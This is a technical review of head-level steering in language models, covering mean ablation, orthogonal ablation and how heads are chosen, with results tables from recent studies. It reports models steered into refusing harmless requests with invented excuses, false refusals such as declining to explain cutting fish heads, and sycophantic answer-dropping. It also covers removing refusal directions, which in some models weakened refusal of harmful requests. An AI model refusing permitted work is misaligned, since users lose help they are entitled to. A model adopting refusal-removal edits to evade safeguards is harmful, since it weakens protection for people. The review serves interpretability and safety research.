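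Izawa and colleagues therefore tested the heads in two ways. Steering them one at a time strengthened the persona. Zeroing the high-scoring heads in layer 20 of Qwen, and then those in two other layers, sharply reduced the persona even with a prompt to adopt it, while zeroing random heads did not. Text coherence stayed stable, as did scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had such heads, but in several layers, so the concentration in one layer may not hold for bigger models.

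*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* uses probes to find a similar concentration in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Only a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes for whether the model would drop a correct answer after the user objected. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the apology that followed it, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue.

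Steering the selected heads cut the rate of abandoned answers from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but steering there left the rate at 41.2%, so high probe accuracy again didn't make steering effective. As a control for the head edits, adding a random vector to head outputs gave rates of 45.1% in Gemma and 42.7% in Llama. This shows that the direction mattered, but not that other heads, edited along their own probe directions, would have done worse.

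Patching studies on other tasks also find a few heads with large effects. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching a handful of top-ranked heads, mostly in middle layers, recovered most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of random heads recovered almost none. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports the same pattern for visual puzzles in Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images and text. The paper says the patch acts after the output matrix, so its patching may contain the error that Huang found in existing code. However, a separate test supports the finding. Zeroing the top three heads lowered accuracy more than zeroing three random ones, both in this model and in a 31-billion-parameter version.

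Some properties are spread across many heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained probes to predict the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and the answer's correctness. Capturing 80% of the predictive signal required 526 of the model's 960 heads, or 55%, and no single head explained more than a tenth of the variance. Editing only a few heads would leave most of the signal for a property like this unchanged.

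A head's importance can depend on which other heads are active, but all the rankings described so far score heads one at a time. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and tuned all the numbers together to make the correct text as likely as possible. It repeated the fit with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models. On a syntax task, about 70% of heads helped in at least one of the ten fits, but no more than 1.5% helped in all of them. Different sets of heads can therefore do the same job, and the 5% of heads with the best individual scores may not be the best set of that size.

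### Whether to choose heads at all

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing heads may be unnecessary, since one could edit all of them. They added the difference between the averages to all heads at a strength of one, and on some models and tasks this did as well as a stronger edit to selected heads, including on new data. They cite Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that successfully editing a model's factual knowledge doesn't depend on locating where the model stores the fact.

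They reply that editing all heads sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant, though not consistently. They also expect selection to matter more for steering several concepts at once or a more specific one, because their three tasks are simple ones where flipping a single variable changes the response. They leave testing this to future work. Their MMLU results also count against the reply, because editing the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower the score most, while editing all heads at a strength of one barely affected it. However, the edits to small sets also used higher strengths, so the strength rather than the selection may have lowered the score.

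Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, provide better evidence for selecting heads. They wanted models to follow the system prompt, written by the developer, when a user's instruction contradicts it. Their edit enlarges the value vectors of the system instruction and shrinks those of the user's instruction, which changes the head outputs indirectly. They selected the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's to the score of the first answer token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which obeyed the system prompt in only 7% to 11% of unedited cases, the choice of heads had these effects:

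| Heads edited | System prompt followed, across four prompt formats | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| All except the selected heads | 5–16% | 0.38% |

An output counted as collapsed if it repeated the same five-token sequence more than twice. Editing all heads was slightly more effective than editing the selected ones but raised the collapse rate about 14-fold, and editing a random half raised it about 17-fold. Even the highest rate is below one output in 200, so the difference may matter only for some uses. Zeng and colleagues also tried a gradient-based score, related to attribution patching, that includes a head's effects through later layers. It gave almost the same accuracy and the same low collapse rate.

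Another reason to leave most heads unedited in mean ablation is that overwriting a head's output discards the information it carries from the prompt, whereas adding a vector keeps it. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, information from earlier tokens can arrive only through attention heads. If every head outputs a fixed average at that position, the first word can no longer depend on the question.

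## Replacing a head's output with a scaled average (mean ablation)

With the heads chosen, the edit itself is a single assignment. For each chosen head $h$ and each token position $t$ that the edit covers, mean ablation sets

$$z_{h,t}\leftarrow\alpha\,\mu^{c}_{h,t}$$

where $\mu^{c}_{h,t}$ is the contrastive mean for that head at that position and $\alpha$ is the strength. The head's own output does not appear on the right-hand side, so later layers receive the same vector whatever the prompt was.

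The mean ablation formula in the GCM preprint by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues omits the scale factor $\alpha$, so anyone who coded it as printed could run the edit only at a scale of 1. The omission is surely a mistake, because the text describes a scaled average and the experiments vary the scale from 1 to 10. The appendix contains a bigger mistake in the formula for difference-in-means steering. The text describes adding a scaled difference between the two averages to the head's output, but the printed formula replaces the output with the difference, which is a different edit.

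### Running the edit

Suppose the prompt is "Respond in prose. What is sorrow?" The model processes all of its tokens in one pass, layer by layer. At each layer that contains a chosen head, the experimenter's code interrupts the computation once the heads have produced $z$, writes the scaled average over the chosen head's output, and lets the output matrix and the later layers run as usual. At the end of the pass, the model picks the first word of its answer, and then it generates the rest one token at a time. In Python, the edit could look like this:

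```
# z has the shape [prompts, positions, heads, head size]
def overwrite(z, layer):
    if z.shape[1] == 1:      # a newly generated token: leave it alone
        return z
    for h in chosen_heads[layer]:
        z[:, -n:, h] = alpha * contrastive_mean[layer][h]
    return z
```

Here each contrastive mean covers the last `n` positions of the prompt, which has at least `n` tokens. The first test works because the model processes the whole prompt at once but only one new token at each later step, so the test would give the wrong result for a one-token prompt.

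In the GCM preprint, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't say whether they also edited newly generated tokens. They describe applying each vector at the same token position of the input query, which suggests that they edited only the prompt. They promise to release their code but don't link to it.

The results of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also imply that the heads worked normally for at least most of the answer. When they overwrote all of Qwen's heads at strength one, between 88% and 92% of the answers on the verse task got full marks for verse, fluency and relevance. If the edit had covered the answer as well, each new word would have depended only on the one before it, and the text could not have been fluent. This is an inference from their grid of results, and it does not show whether they edited every position of the prompt or only some.

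### How an edit to the prompt reaches the answer

An edit applied only to the prompt can still keep the answer in verse a hundred words in, because the model reuses what it computed for the prompt. Each layer computes and stores a key and a value for every token, so the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new word. The heads at later positions attend to these stored keys and values.

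An edit to a head in layer 10 changes the residual stream at the edited positions from that layer onwards. Layers 11 and above compute their keys and values for the prompt from the changed stream, so the edit can affect every token of the answer through attention. The keys and values of layers 1 to 10 stay the same, because the model computes them before the edit takes effect. An edit in the last layer can therefore directly affect only the first token of the answer, since no later layer stores its effect.

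*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study on refusal, gives some evidence that, of the two stored vectors, the value matters more. It traced the effects of steering vectors through the model and found that they act mainly through the values, which determine what later heads copy, and hardly at all through the attention scores, which determine where those heads attend. The study covers steering vectors applied at a layer, so it is only indirect evidence about overwritten heads.

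The answer also reinforces its own style. Once the model has written two lines of verse, its heads can attend to those lines, which makes more verse likely. An edit at the start may be enough for a style like this, whereas a behaviour that the model has to produce anew in each sentence might fade. An experimenter who sees such fading can extend the edit to new tokens, but must then decide which average to use, because the contrastive prompts have no position that corresponds to the hundredth word of an answer. The simplest option is to reuse the average from the last prompt position. This also loses the most content, because the chosen heads then pass on no information from the prompt or the answer while the model writes.

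### What the overwrite inserts and what it erases

Write the head's output on an original prompt as the original mean plus a remainder, $z=\mu^{o}+r$, leaving out the subscripts. The overwrite changes that output by

$$\alpha\mu^{c}-z=(\mu^{c}-\mu^{o})+(\alpha-1)\mu^{c}-r$$

The bracket is $d$, the difference between the averages. Adding it turns the typical prose output into the typical verse output. The term $-r$ removes the part of the head's output that is specific to this prompt. The middle term is zero at strength one and grows with the strength.

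Mean ablation can erase information the model needs. Suppose a head copies the word "sorrow" from the question to the position where the answer begins. After the replacement, the head outputs only its scaled average over the fifty verse prompts at that position, so the model loses the copied word and any unrelated function the head had there.

The model can often recover the lost content from elsewhere. Other heads may carry the same word. Each prompt position also still holds its own token, since the token's embedding enters the residual stream without passing through any head. Heads at later positions can read it there, which is presumably how Qwen stayed on topic with all its heads overwritten. The model can't easily recover information that requires combining several tokens of the prompt, such as who did what to whom in a story, if the overwritten heads did the combining. Short questions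 such as "What is sorrow?" barely test for this loss.

Difference-in-means steering replaces $z$ with $z+\alpha d$, so it keeps $r$ at every strength. At strength one, steering and mean ablation both produce exactly $\mu^{c}$ when averaged over the original prompts. The only difference is that mean ablation removes each prompt's remainder $r$.

Higher strengths pull them apart, as the invented two-dimensional head from earlier shows. The prose average is (7, 0) and the verse average is (9, 4), so $d$ is (2, 4). Let the head output (6, 1) on one particular prose prompt:

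| Edit | Strength 1 | Strength 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | (9, 4) | (63, 28) |
| Difference-in-means steering | (8, 5) | (20, 29) |

Verse and prose differ twice as much in the second number as in the first. At strength 7, difference-in-means steering preserves that proportion, adding 14 to the first number and 28 to the second. Mean ablation adds 57 and 27, so most of its change is to the first number, where the head's output is large for both styles. Multiplying the contrastive mean multiplies everything in it, including both the constant that the head outputs on any text and whatever subject matter the contrastive prompts share.

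### Why the strength has to exceed one

At strength one, mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average output on verse prompts, which is a vector of ordinary size. This often has no effect when the experimenter edits only a few heads, because the more numerous unedited heads still compute what they would for a prose prompt.

Qwen's results on the refusal task, which steers the model into declining harmless requests, show the trade-off between how many heads are overwritten and how strongly. With heads chosen by activation patching, overwriting 10% of them at strength 1 made the model refuse in 14% of cases. Refusals rose to 100% when 6% of the heads were overwritten at strength 7, and to 96% when half were overwritten at strength 1. Combining the two changes failed in Qwen, where overwriting half of the heads at strength 7 produced refusals in only 4% of cases.

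Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got their best results from small sets of heads at strengths of 5 to 10. If a head's output hardly varies between prompts, a strength of 7 sends later layers an output about seven times as long as any they have received from it before. For other heads, the increase is smaller, because the average of a set of outputs is never longer than their mean length and can be several times shorter if they point in many different directions. Scaling up such a short average partly restores a normal length, though not a normal direction. The preprint's results don't show which case applies, but anyone repeating the work could easily check by comparing the length of $\alpha\mu^{c}$ with the lengths of the recorded outputs.

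Language models typically rescale the residual stream to about the same overall size before each layer. A very long vector from one head therefore also shrinks everything else that the next layer receives, including information from the prompt.

### Results against difference-in-means steering

Difference-in-means steering is a hard baseline to beat, because its simple direction has outperformed more elaborate ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier comparisons. The first tested three directions for steering selected head outputs in Inference-Time Intervention, a method meant to make models more truthful: the weights of a logistic regression classifier, a direction from contrast-consistent search (which needs no labels), and the difference between the class averages. The last steered decisively better than the other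 two. Marks and Tegmark later compared the same three kinds of direction on a small set of hidden states, with inputs unlike those used to find the directions, and got the same result.

The table below gives steering success rates from the GCM experiments, with heads chosen by activation patching. Each number is again an average over all tested combinations of strength and number of heads.

| Model and task | Mean ablation | Difference-in-means steering |
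|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, less sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, verse | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| OLMo, refusal | about 0.5 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, less sycophancy | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| OLMo, verse | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SOLAR, refusal | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| SOLAR, less sycophancy | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| SOLAR, verse | 0.13 | 0.46 |

(The approximate entry for OLMo follows from mean ablation's average of about 0.39 over all nine cases.)

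Mean ablation and orthogonal ablation perform similarly on refusal and sycophancy in Qwen and OLMo. Mean ablation performs worse on verse in every model, and on everything in SOLAR.

These averages combine how well an edit works at its best with how many settings it works at. On sycophancy in SOLAR, mean ablation reached 98% success with 5% of heads at strength 6, about as good as difference-in-means steering's best result. But at strength 10, with 6% to 10% of heads, mean ablation never succeeded, while difference-in-means steering still succeeded in 66% to 98% of cases. Most of the gap between 0.46 and 0.79 comes from settings like these, which a quick test would rule out.

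On Qwen's verse task the order even reverses. With at most 10% of heads edited, mean ablation peaked at 96% success (8% of heads, strength 9) and difference-in-means steering at 82%. But overwriting 9% of the heads instead of 8% cut mean ablation's success from 96% to 10%. With heads chosen by attribution patching, a similar drop, from 98% to 14%, came between 7% and 8%. Each step may have added a few heads that the model can't do without, and replacing their output with nine times its average may have done severe damage. Difference-in-means steering also dropped sharply on this task, from 80% to 22% when 5% of the heads were edited instead of 4% (strength 10, heads chosen by activation patching).

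On OLMo's verse task, mean ablation averaged between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on how the experimenters chose the heads. A few settings could still have worked well despite these low averages. Difference-in-means steering averaged up to 0.36 on the same task, and reached 94% when applied at strength 10 to 9% of heads, chosen by attribution patching.

The grid is also somewhat unfair to mean ablation. The same strength can produce changes of different sizes, because mean ablation multiplies the whole average while the other edit multiplies a difference that is often much shorter. Whole-number strengths from 1 to 10 may suit the difference but be too high and too far apart for the average. A comparison in which both edits changed the head's output by the same amount would be more informative, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not run one.

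A more serious gap is that all these figures come from the prompts that supplied the averages, so they don't show how well mean ablation works on new prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested other datasets, with 300 samples each, but only for difference-in-means steering, which succeeded in 40% to 80% of cases on refusal and 20% to 80% on verse. There is more reason to worry about mean ablation, because it would insert the shared subject matter of the original prompts, such as haikus, and erase what the new prompt would have contributed to the head's output.

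### Trained edits as a second comparator

Representation fine-tuning, the third edit in the GCM experiments, overwrites part of a head's output and keeps the rest. Its standard low-rank form is

$$z\leftarrow z+R^{\top}(Wz+b-Rz)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular vectors of length one. $Rz$ is the part of the head's output $z$ that lies along them, and the formula replaces it with a learned value, $Wz+b$. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ until the model gives the contrastive response to the original prompt. Mean ablation replaces all of the head's dimensions and needs no training.

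The preprint's overall averages imply that the trained edit scored only about 0.30 over the whole grid with heads chosen by activation patching, even though it learns from the desired responses. It beat mean ablation on verse in OLMo (0.33 against 0.16) and on sycophancy in SOLAR (0.58 against 0.46). On verse in SOLAR it scored 0.00 however the heads were chosen, which looks more like a failure of training or scaling than a weakness of the method itself. Training also sets the size of the edit, so averaging over ten strengths may lower its score by including strengths it was not meant to use.

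### What steered answers look like

The GCM preprint gives one example per task without naming the edit or the model used, so the examples illustrate steering in general and can't be attributed to mean ablation. Asked "What is sorrow?", the unsteered model answers in two sentences of plain prose, defining sorrow as an emotional response to loss or disappointment. The steered model writes four short lines of verse about shadows, tears and heartache. The first line, "hides in shadows", has no subject or capital letter, as if a word were missing before it. The edit may have disturbed the start of the answer, where its effect is most direct, but one sample isn't enough to establish that.

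On the refusal task, the model is asked to write a public speech promoting peace. Before steering, it writes the speech. After steering, it apologises, calls promoting peace a noble goal, and declines, saying that the text might seem to glorify violence. The steered model evidently still has access to the topic, since it mentions the topic in its excuse. Steering makes the model refuse, and the model comes up with an absurd reason to justify the refusal.

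### Overwriting heads with values from another model

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher repaired a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice by overwriting the outputs of 17 of its 784 attention heads. The fine-tuned model and the original, well-behaved model read the same prompt, and the code copied each chosen head's output from the original to the fine-tuned model. The copied values were specific to each question, so overwriting didn't erase the prompt. This isn't mean ablation in the sense used here, because the values weren't averaged over prompts or multiplied by a strength, although the step that overwrites $z$ is the same.

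The search for heads started from 1,008 components, the 784 heads plus 224 slices of the feed-forward layers. It tested promising components one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions, then built up a set step by step, keeping a component only if it improved the set without harming performance on science questions. The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A language model that did not know which version had written which answer then judged the replies to 36 new medical questions:

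| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model, 17 heads overwritten | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The repaired model kept its perfect score on an easy science test. The researcher also tried a separate repair on the same questions, removing a single direction from the residual stream, but this produced only 10 safe answers and 18 unsafe ones. Mean ablation also worked on Llama-3.1-8B after the researcher loosened one setting of the search. Safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

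The choice of heads mattered. On the multiple-choice questions, editing the 17 selected heads shifted the score towards safe answers by 8.0 logits (the units of the model's raw token scores), compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. The same edit raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, so part of the gain may not be specific to medical advice. The researcher used one random seed and a small set of questions.

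This result is only partly encouraging for mean ablation. Seventeen heads at normal strength, about 2% of the total, were enough here, whereas in the GCM experiments a few per cent of heads at strength one had almost no effect on refusal or verse. Three differences could explain this. First, the pasted values were specific to each question. Second, the search chose the heads as a set, while GCM scored them one at a time. Third, the fine-tuning trained a small addition to the network and left the original weights frozen, so the edit had to restore a behaviour the network could still produce, which may be easier than installing a new one.

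Pasting values this way requires running both models, which makes the repair pointless in many applications. Inserting the original model's average head outputs over a set of medical questions would remove the need for a second model and make the repair true mean ablation. The experiment didn't include that version, which would have shown directly how much of the repair depends on values specific to each question.

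## Removing one direction from a head's output (orthogonal ablation)

Orthogonal ablation removes only the part of a head's output that lies along one direction, whereas mean ablation discards everything the head computed for the prompt. If a head represents the word "sorrow" and the request for verse along different directions, orthogonal ablation can remove the request and keep most of "sorrow". Because it adds nothing in place of what it removes, it is better suited to suppressing a behaviour than to producing one.

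### The formula and its properties

Let $z$ be a head's output and $u$ a vector of length one, usually the head's difference-in-means direction. The dot product $z\cdot u$ is the component of $z$ along $u$. Orthogonal ablation sets

$$z'=z-(z\cdot u)\,u$$

The result has no component along $u$, because

$$z'\cdot u=z\cdot u-(z\cdot u)(u\cdot u)=0$$

Applying the edit a second time therefore changes nothing, and an output that was already perpendicular to $u$ stays as it was. The removed part is at right angles to what remains, so by Pythagoras's theorem

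$$\lVert z'\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-(z\cdot u)^2$$

and the output can shrink but never grow. In the invented two-dimensional head from earlier, skipping the normalisation and using the raw difference (2, 4) would subtract 20 times too much.

That head's average output is (7, 0) for prose requests and (9, 4) for verse requests. Their components along $u$, which is about (0.45, 0.89), are 3.1 and 7.6. The edit moves both averages to (5.6, −2.8). They always end up at the same point because they differ only along $u$. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, the projection removes all linearly accessible information about the concept, meaning anything a linear classifier could use. Strictly, that holds only for the prompts used to compute the averages. On new prompts the two averages will usually still differ a little, and later layers are not linear, so they may respond to differences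 that a linear classifier would miss.

After the edit, the head no longer passes information to later layers about whether the user asked for verse or prose. The model's response then depends on its other components and its default tendencies.

In code, the edit takes one line:

```
def remove_direction(z, u):            # u has length one
    return z - (z @ u)[..., None] * u
```

Orthogonal ablation edits the head's current output, so the same operation works at every prompt position and on every generated token, without the separate average for each position that mean ablation needs. The experimenter still has to assume that a direction recorded at one position means the same thing at the others.

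### Removing several directions

A behaviour may occupy more than one direction. To remove $k$ of them together, stack them as the rows of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$P=V^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{-1}V,\qquad z'=(I-P)\,z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use this formula on the residual stream, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse so that it still works if some directions are redundant.

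If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the formula subtracts each component separately. Otherwise, the middle factor corrects for their overlap. Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.5, and the head outputs exactly $u_1$. Its components along the two are 1 and 0.5, and subtracting both would leave $-0.5\,u_2$, which still lies along one of the directions being removed. The projection matrix correctly gives the zero vector.

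Removing each extra direction takes away a larger share of a head's output than of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a random direction accounts for on average 1/64 of the squared length of a head's output, but only 1/768 of that of the residual stream. Removing 64 independent directions from a head's output sets it to zero, which is the same as zero ablation.

At the other extreme, $u$ is a coordinate axis, and the edit sets a single number in $z$ to zero. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) defines this edit and calls the single output dimension a neuron.

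### Three places to remove a direction

The same projection can act on three vectors. Below, $W$ is the head's slice of the output matrix, $x$ is the residual stream, and $r$ is a unit vector in the residual stream.

| What the edit changes | Edit | Numbers in the direction (GPT-2 small) |
|---|---|---|
| The head's output | $z\leftarrow z-(z\cdot u)\,u$ | 64 |
| What the head writes to the residual stream | $Wz\leftarrow Wz-(r\cdot Wz)\,r$ | 768 |
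| The whole residual stream | $x\leftarrow x-(x\cdot r)\,r$ | 768 |

Most published directions are of the residual-stream kind. An experimenter who has such a direction and wants to stop one head from writing it can still do so by editing $z$. The component of the head's write along $r$ is

$$r\cdot(Wz)=(W^{\top}r)\cdot z$$

Call $W^{\top}r$ by the shorter name $g$. It has 64 numbers, and the head writes nothing along $r$ exactly when $z$ is perpendicular to $g$. Projecting $g$ out of $z$ gives

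$$z'=z-\frac{z\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g,\qquad r\cdot(Wz')=g\cdot z'=0$$

so the write is free of $r$. (If $g$ is zero, the head cannot write along $r$ at all, and there is nothing to remove.)

This is not the same edit as projecting $r$ out of the write. Multiplying $z'$ by $W$ shows what reaches the residual stream:

$$Wz'=Wz-\frac{r\cdot Wz}{g\cdot g}\,WW^{\top}r$$

Editing the write directly subtracts a multiple of $r$ from it, while editing $z$ subtracts a multiple of $WW^{\top}r$ from the write, which usually points in a different direction from $r$. The two edits give the same result only if $WW^{\top}r$ is a multiple of $r$ or the original write had no component along $r$.

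A small example shows the side effect. Let a head with two outputs write to a stream with three numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=(2,1),\qquad r=(1,0,0)$$

The head writes (2, 3, 1). Projecting $r$ out of this write gives (0, 3, 1). Editing $z$ instead, with $g=(1,0)$, changes $z$ to (0, 1) and the write to (0, 1, 1). Both edits set the first number to zero, as intended, but editing $z$ also lowers the second from 3 to 1. Each edit is the smallest that works in its own space, but the smallest change to $z$ may change the write more than necessary.

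Editing what the head writes to the residual stream is therefore cleaner when the direction comes from that stream. This is also easy to do, even though the layer's output mixes all the heads together. The experimenter computes $g\cdot z$ before the output matrix is applied, then subtracts that multiple of $r$ from the layer's output.

When the direction $u$ comes from the head's own averages, the natural choice is to project it out of $z$ directly. This doesn't remove $Wu$, the direction that $u$ becomes in the residual stream, from the head's write. In the example, $u=(1,0)$ gives $Wu=(1,1,0)$, and the edited write $(0,1,1)$ still has a component along $Wu$. Someone who checks the edit by looking for $Wu$ in the residual stream could wrongly conclude that the code failed.

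A better check is to confirm that the code edits the right numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) rebuild each head's output from its attention weights and value vectors and compare the result with what enters the output matrix. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the relative error was 0.0002 with the correct layout and between 1.39 and 1.50 when they reversed or shifted the order of the heads or left out a transpose. All of these mistakes leave the array with the right shape, so the program would have run without an error message. The check would also detect the mistake Huang found in existing code, where the edit was applied after the heads had been mixed.

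### What other components can still write

Removing $r$ from one head's output doesn't remove it from the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings, 143 other heads and 12 feed-forward layers also write to the residual stream, and any of them may write along $r$. The stream may also already contain $r$ when it reaches the edited head. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows that removing a direction from the stream everywhere is equivalent to stopping every component from writing along it. Editing one head covers only a slice of one of the matrices that write to the stream. The edit can change the model's behaviour only if later layers depend on what that head writes along $r$.

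Removing $r$ from the whole stream at a single layer can also fail, because later layers may write it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore took a direction from layer 40 of its model and projected it out at all 80 layers.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) compared the two approaches in models that take speech as input, scoring how strongly the model's first word leaned towards refusing. In the model they studied most closely, removing a direction at one early layer barely changed the score, although a linear classifier could read the contrast there almost perfectly. Removing a direction at each of eight consecutive layers, starting from that one, had 85% of the effect of a single removal at a more sensitive layer just after them. Self-repair by later layers could explain this, but the last of the eight layers also had a large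 effect by itself, so the result doesn't settle whether self-repair is the cause.

Head-level steering therefore depends more on the choice of heads than an edit to the whole stream does. If the behaviour reaches later layers through five heads and the experimenter edits only three, the other two may be enough to keep it going.

### Why zero may not be the neutral value

Plain projection sets the component along $u$ to zero, which is harmless only if ordinary outputs have an average component near zero. Let $m$ be the head's average output on ordinary text. The component then splits into two parts:

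$$z\cdot u=m\cdot u+(z-m)\cdot u$$

The first part is a share of the constant that the head supplies on any text. The second part varies from prompt to prompt and carries the behaviour. Projection removes both, so it has the same problem as zero ablation, but only along one direction. In the invented example, an average prose output loses 3.1 along $u$, although it contains no request for verse. It ends up at (5.6, −2.8), farther from the verse average than it started.

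The mean-centred variant leaves the constant in place:

$$z'=z-\big((z-m)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Orthogonal ablation sets the component of the head's output along $u$ to $m\cdot u$ for every prompt, where $m$ is the head's average output over a chosen set of prompts. This is effectively mean ablation in one dimension, and the other 63 dimensions of a GPT-2 head still vary with the text. The experimenter has to choose which prompts to average over. Averaging over prompts without the behaviour sets the component to its usual value when the behaviour is absent, while averaging over both kinds of prompt sets it midway between its usual values with and without the behaviour.

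Casademunt, who works on removing concepts from a model during fine-tuning, explained in an online comment that fixing a direction at any constant value stops it from carrying information about the input. Zero therefore works as well as the mean if that is the only goal. But Casademunt acknowledges that the constant can still alter the model's behaviour, which is a reason to choose it carefully when steering.

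*Centered Ablation* measured how far zero is from neutral, but only in the residual stream after the last layer. Activations there cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin. In three models, the average of ordinary activations had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all activations. If the behaviour direction overlaps with this shared direction, removing the behaviour direction changes every text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.44, and plain projection changed 44% of the model's answers to ordinary requests. Weakening the edit shrinks the wanted and unwanted changes in proportion, so it doesn't make the edit more selective.

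The fix that *Centered Ablation* proposes is to correct the direction and keep zero as the target. If $\hat m$ is the shared direction scaled to length one, the corrected direction is

$$u^{*}=\frac{u-(u\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m}{\lVert u-(u\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m\rVert}$$

Ordinary activations average about zero along $u^{*}$, so removing their component in that direction changes them little. In Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered the share of changed answers from 44% to 26%. Across the four models with the largest overlaps, it preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the ordinary answers than plain projection did.

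Mean-centring also did worse than the corrected direction in those models, changing 39 to 46 percentage points more of the ordinary answers. It protects the average text, but the length of the shared component varies between texts, and the edit erases some of that variation if $u$ overlaps with the shared direction. Mean-centring does remove slightly more of the behaviour, because it keeps the full difference between the two averages.

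No comparable measurement exists for behaviour directions inside heads. An experimenter can make one from the recordings alone by comparing $m\cdot u$ with the distance between the two averages. If $m\cdot u$ is much smaller than that distance, plain projection should be safe enough.

### Restoring the original length

Projection also shortens the output. Foo and Lee compensate by rescaling what is left:

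$$z'\leftarrow\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert z_\perp\rVert}\,z_\perp,\qquad z_\perp=z-(z\cdot u)\,u$$

Rescaling keeps the activation at the overall size that later layers normally receive, but it also enlarges everything the edit was meant to leave alone. The scaling factor is close to one when the component along $u$ is small. If that component accounts for 60% of the squared length, about the same share as in the invented head's average verse output, everything else grows by 58%.

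The variants give quite different results for the two averages of that head, if the prose average serves as ordinary text:

| Edit | Prose average (7, 0) | Verse average (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | (5.6, −2.8) | (5.6, −2.8) |
| Mean-centred on the prose average | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |
| Mean-centred on the midpoint | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |
| Projection along the corrected direction | (7, 0) | (9, 0) |
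| Plain projection, length restored | (6.3, −3.1) | (8.8, −4.4) |

Restoring the length makes the two averages differ again. They point the same way, but the verse output is longer, so later layers could in principle still distinguish the requests. This matters less in the residual stream, where the next layer typically rescales its input. A head's output isn't rescaled before the model adds it to the stream, so a longer $z$ has a larger effect. For a head, there is little reason to restore the length unless the plain edit makes the text worse.

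### Reducing false refusals

The technique became popular in 2024, when *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that removing one direction from the whole residual stream reduced refusals in 13 chat models.

A more useful application is to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?". In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction from such requests and ordinary ones, and removed it from the residual stream at every layer and position. The false refusals largely stopped, but the model also became much less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the direction had captured refusal in general.

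They then computed a second direction, $t$, from harmful requests, and cleaned the false-refusal direction $w$ before using it:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,(w\cdot t)\,t$$

When $\lambda=1$ and $t$ has length one, this is orthogonal ablation applied to the steering direction. Removing $w'$ from the model's activations then leaves the component along $t$ intact. The table shows how often models answered harmless requests that sound alarming, before and after this edit. The first test set comes from the benchmark that supplied the direction, and the other two were new.

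| Model | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest (hard subset) | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% | 61% → 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% | 96% → 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% | 59% → 65% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% | 67% → 68% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% | 67% → 66% |

The gains were largest on the benchmark used to find the direction and nearly absent on OKTest. After the edit, every model still answered at most about 6% of harmful requests, though the rate rose for some models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one point. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted a reply to a harmless request as an answer unless it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an evasive or useless reply would also have counted.

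A lower $\lambda$ makes the model less cautious in ambiguous cases. When a user asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama-2-7B refused at $\lambda=1$, calling the practice unsafe and unhygienic, but gave instructions at $\lambda=0.6$. A partial correction ($\lambda<1$) leaves some of $t$ in the direction, so removing that direction also weakens the caution that $t$ represents.

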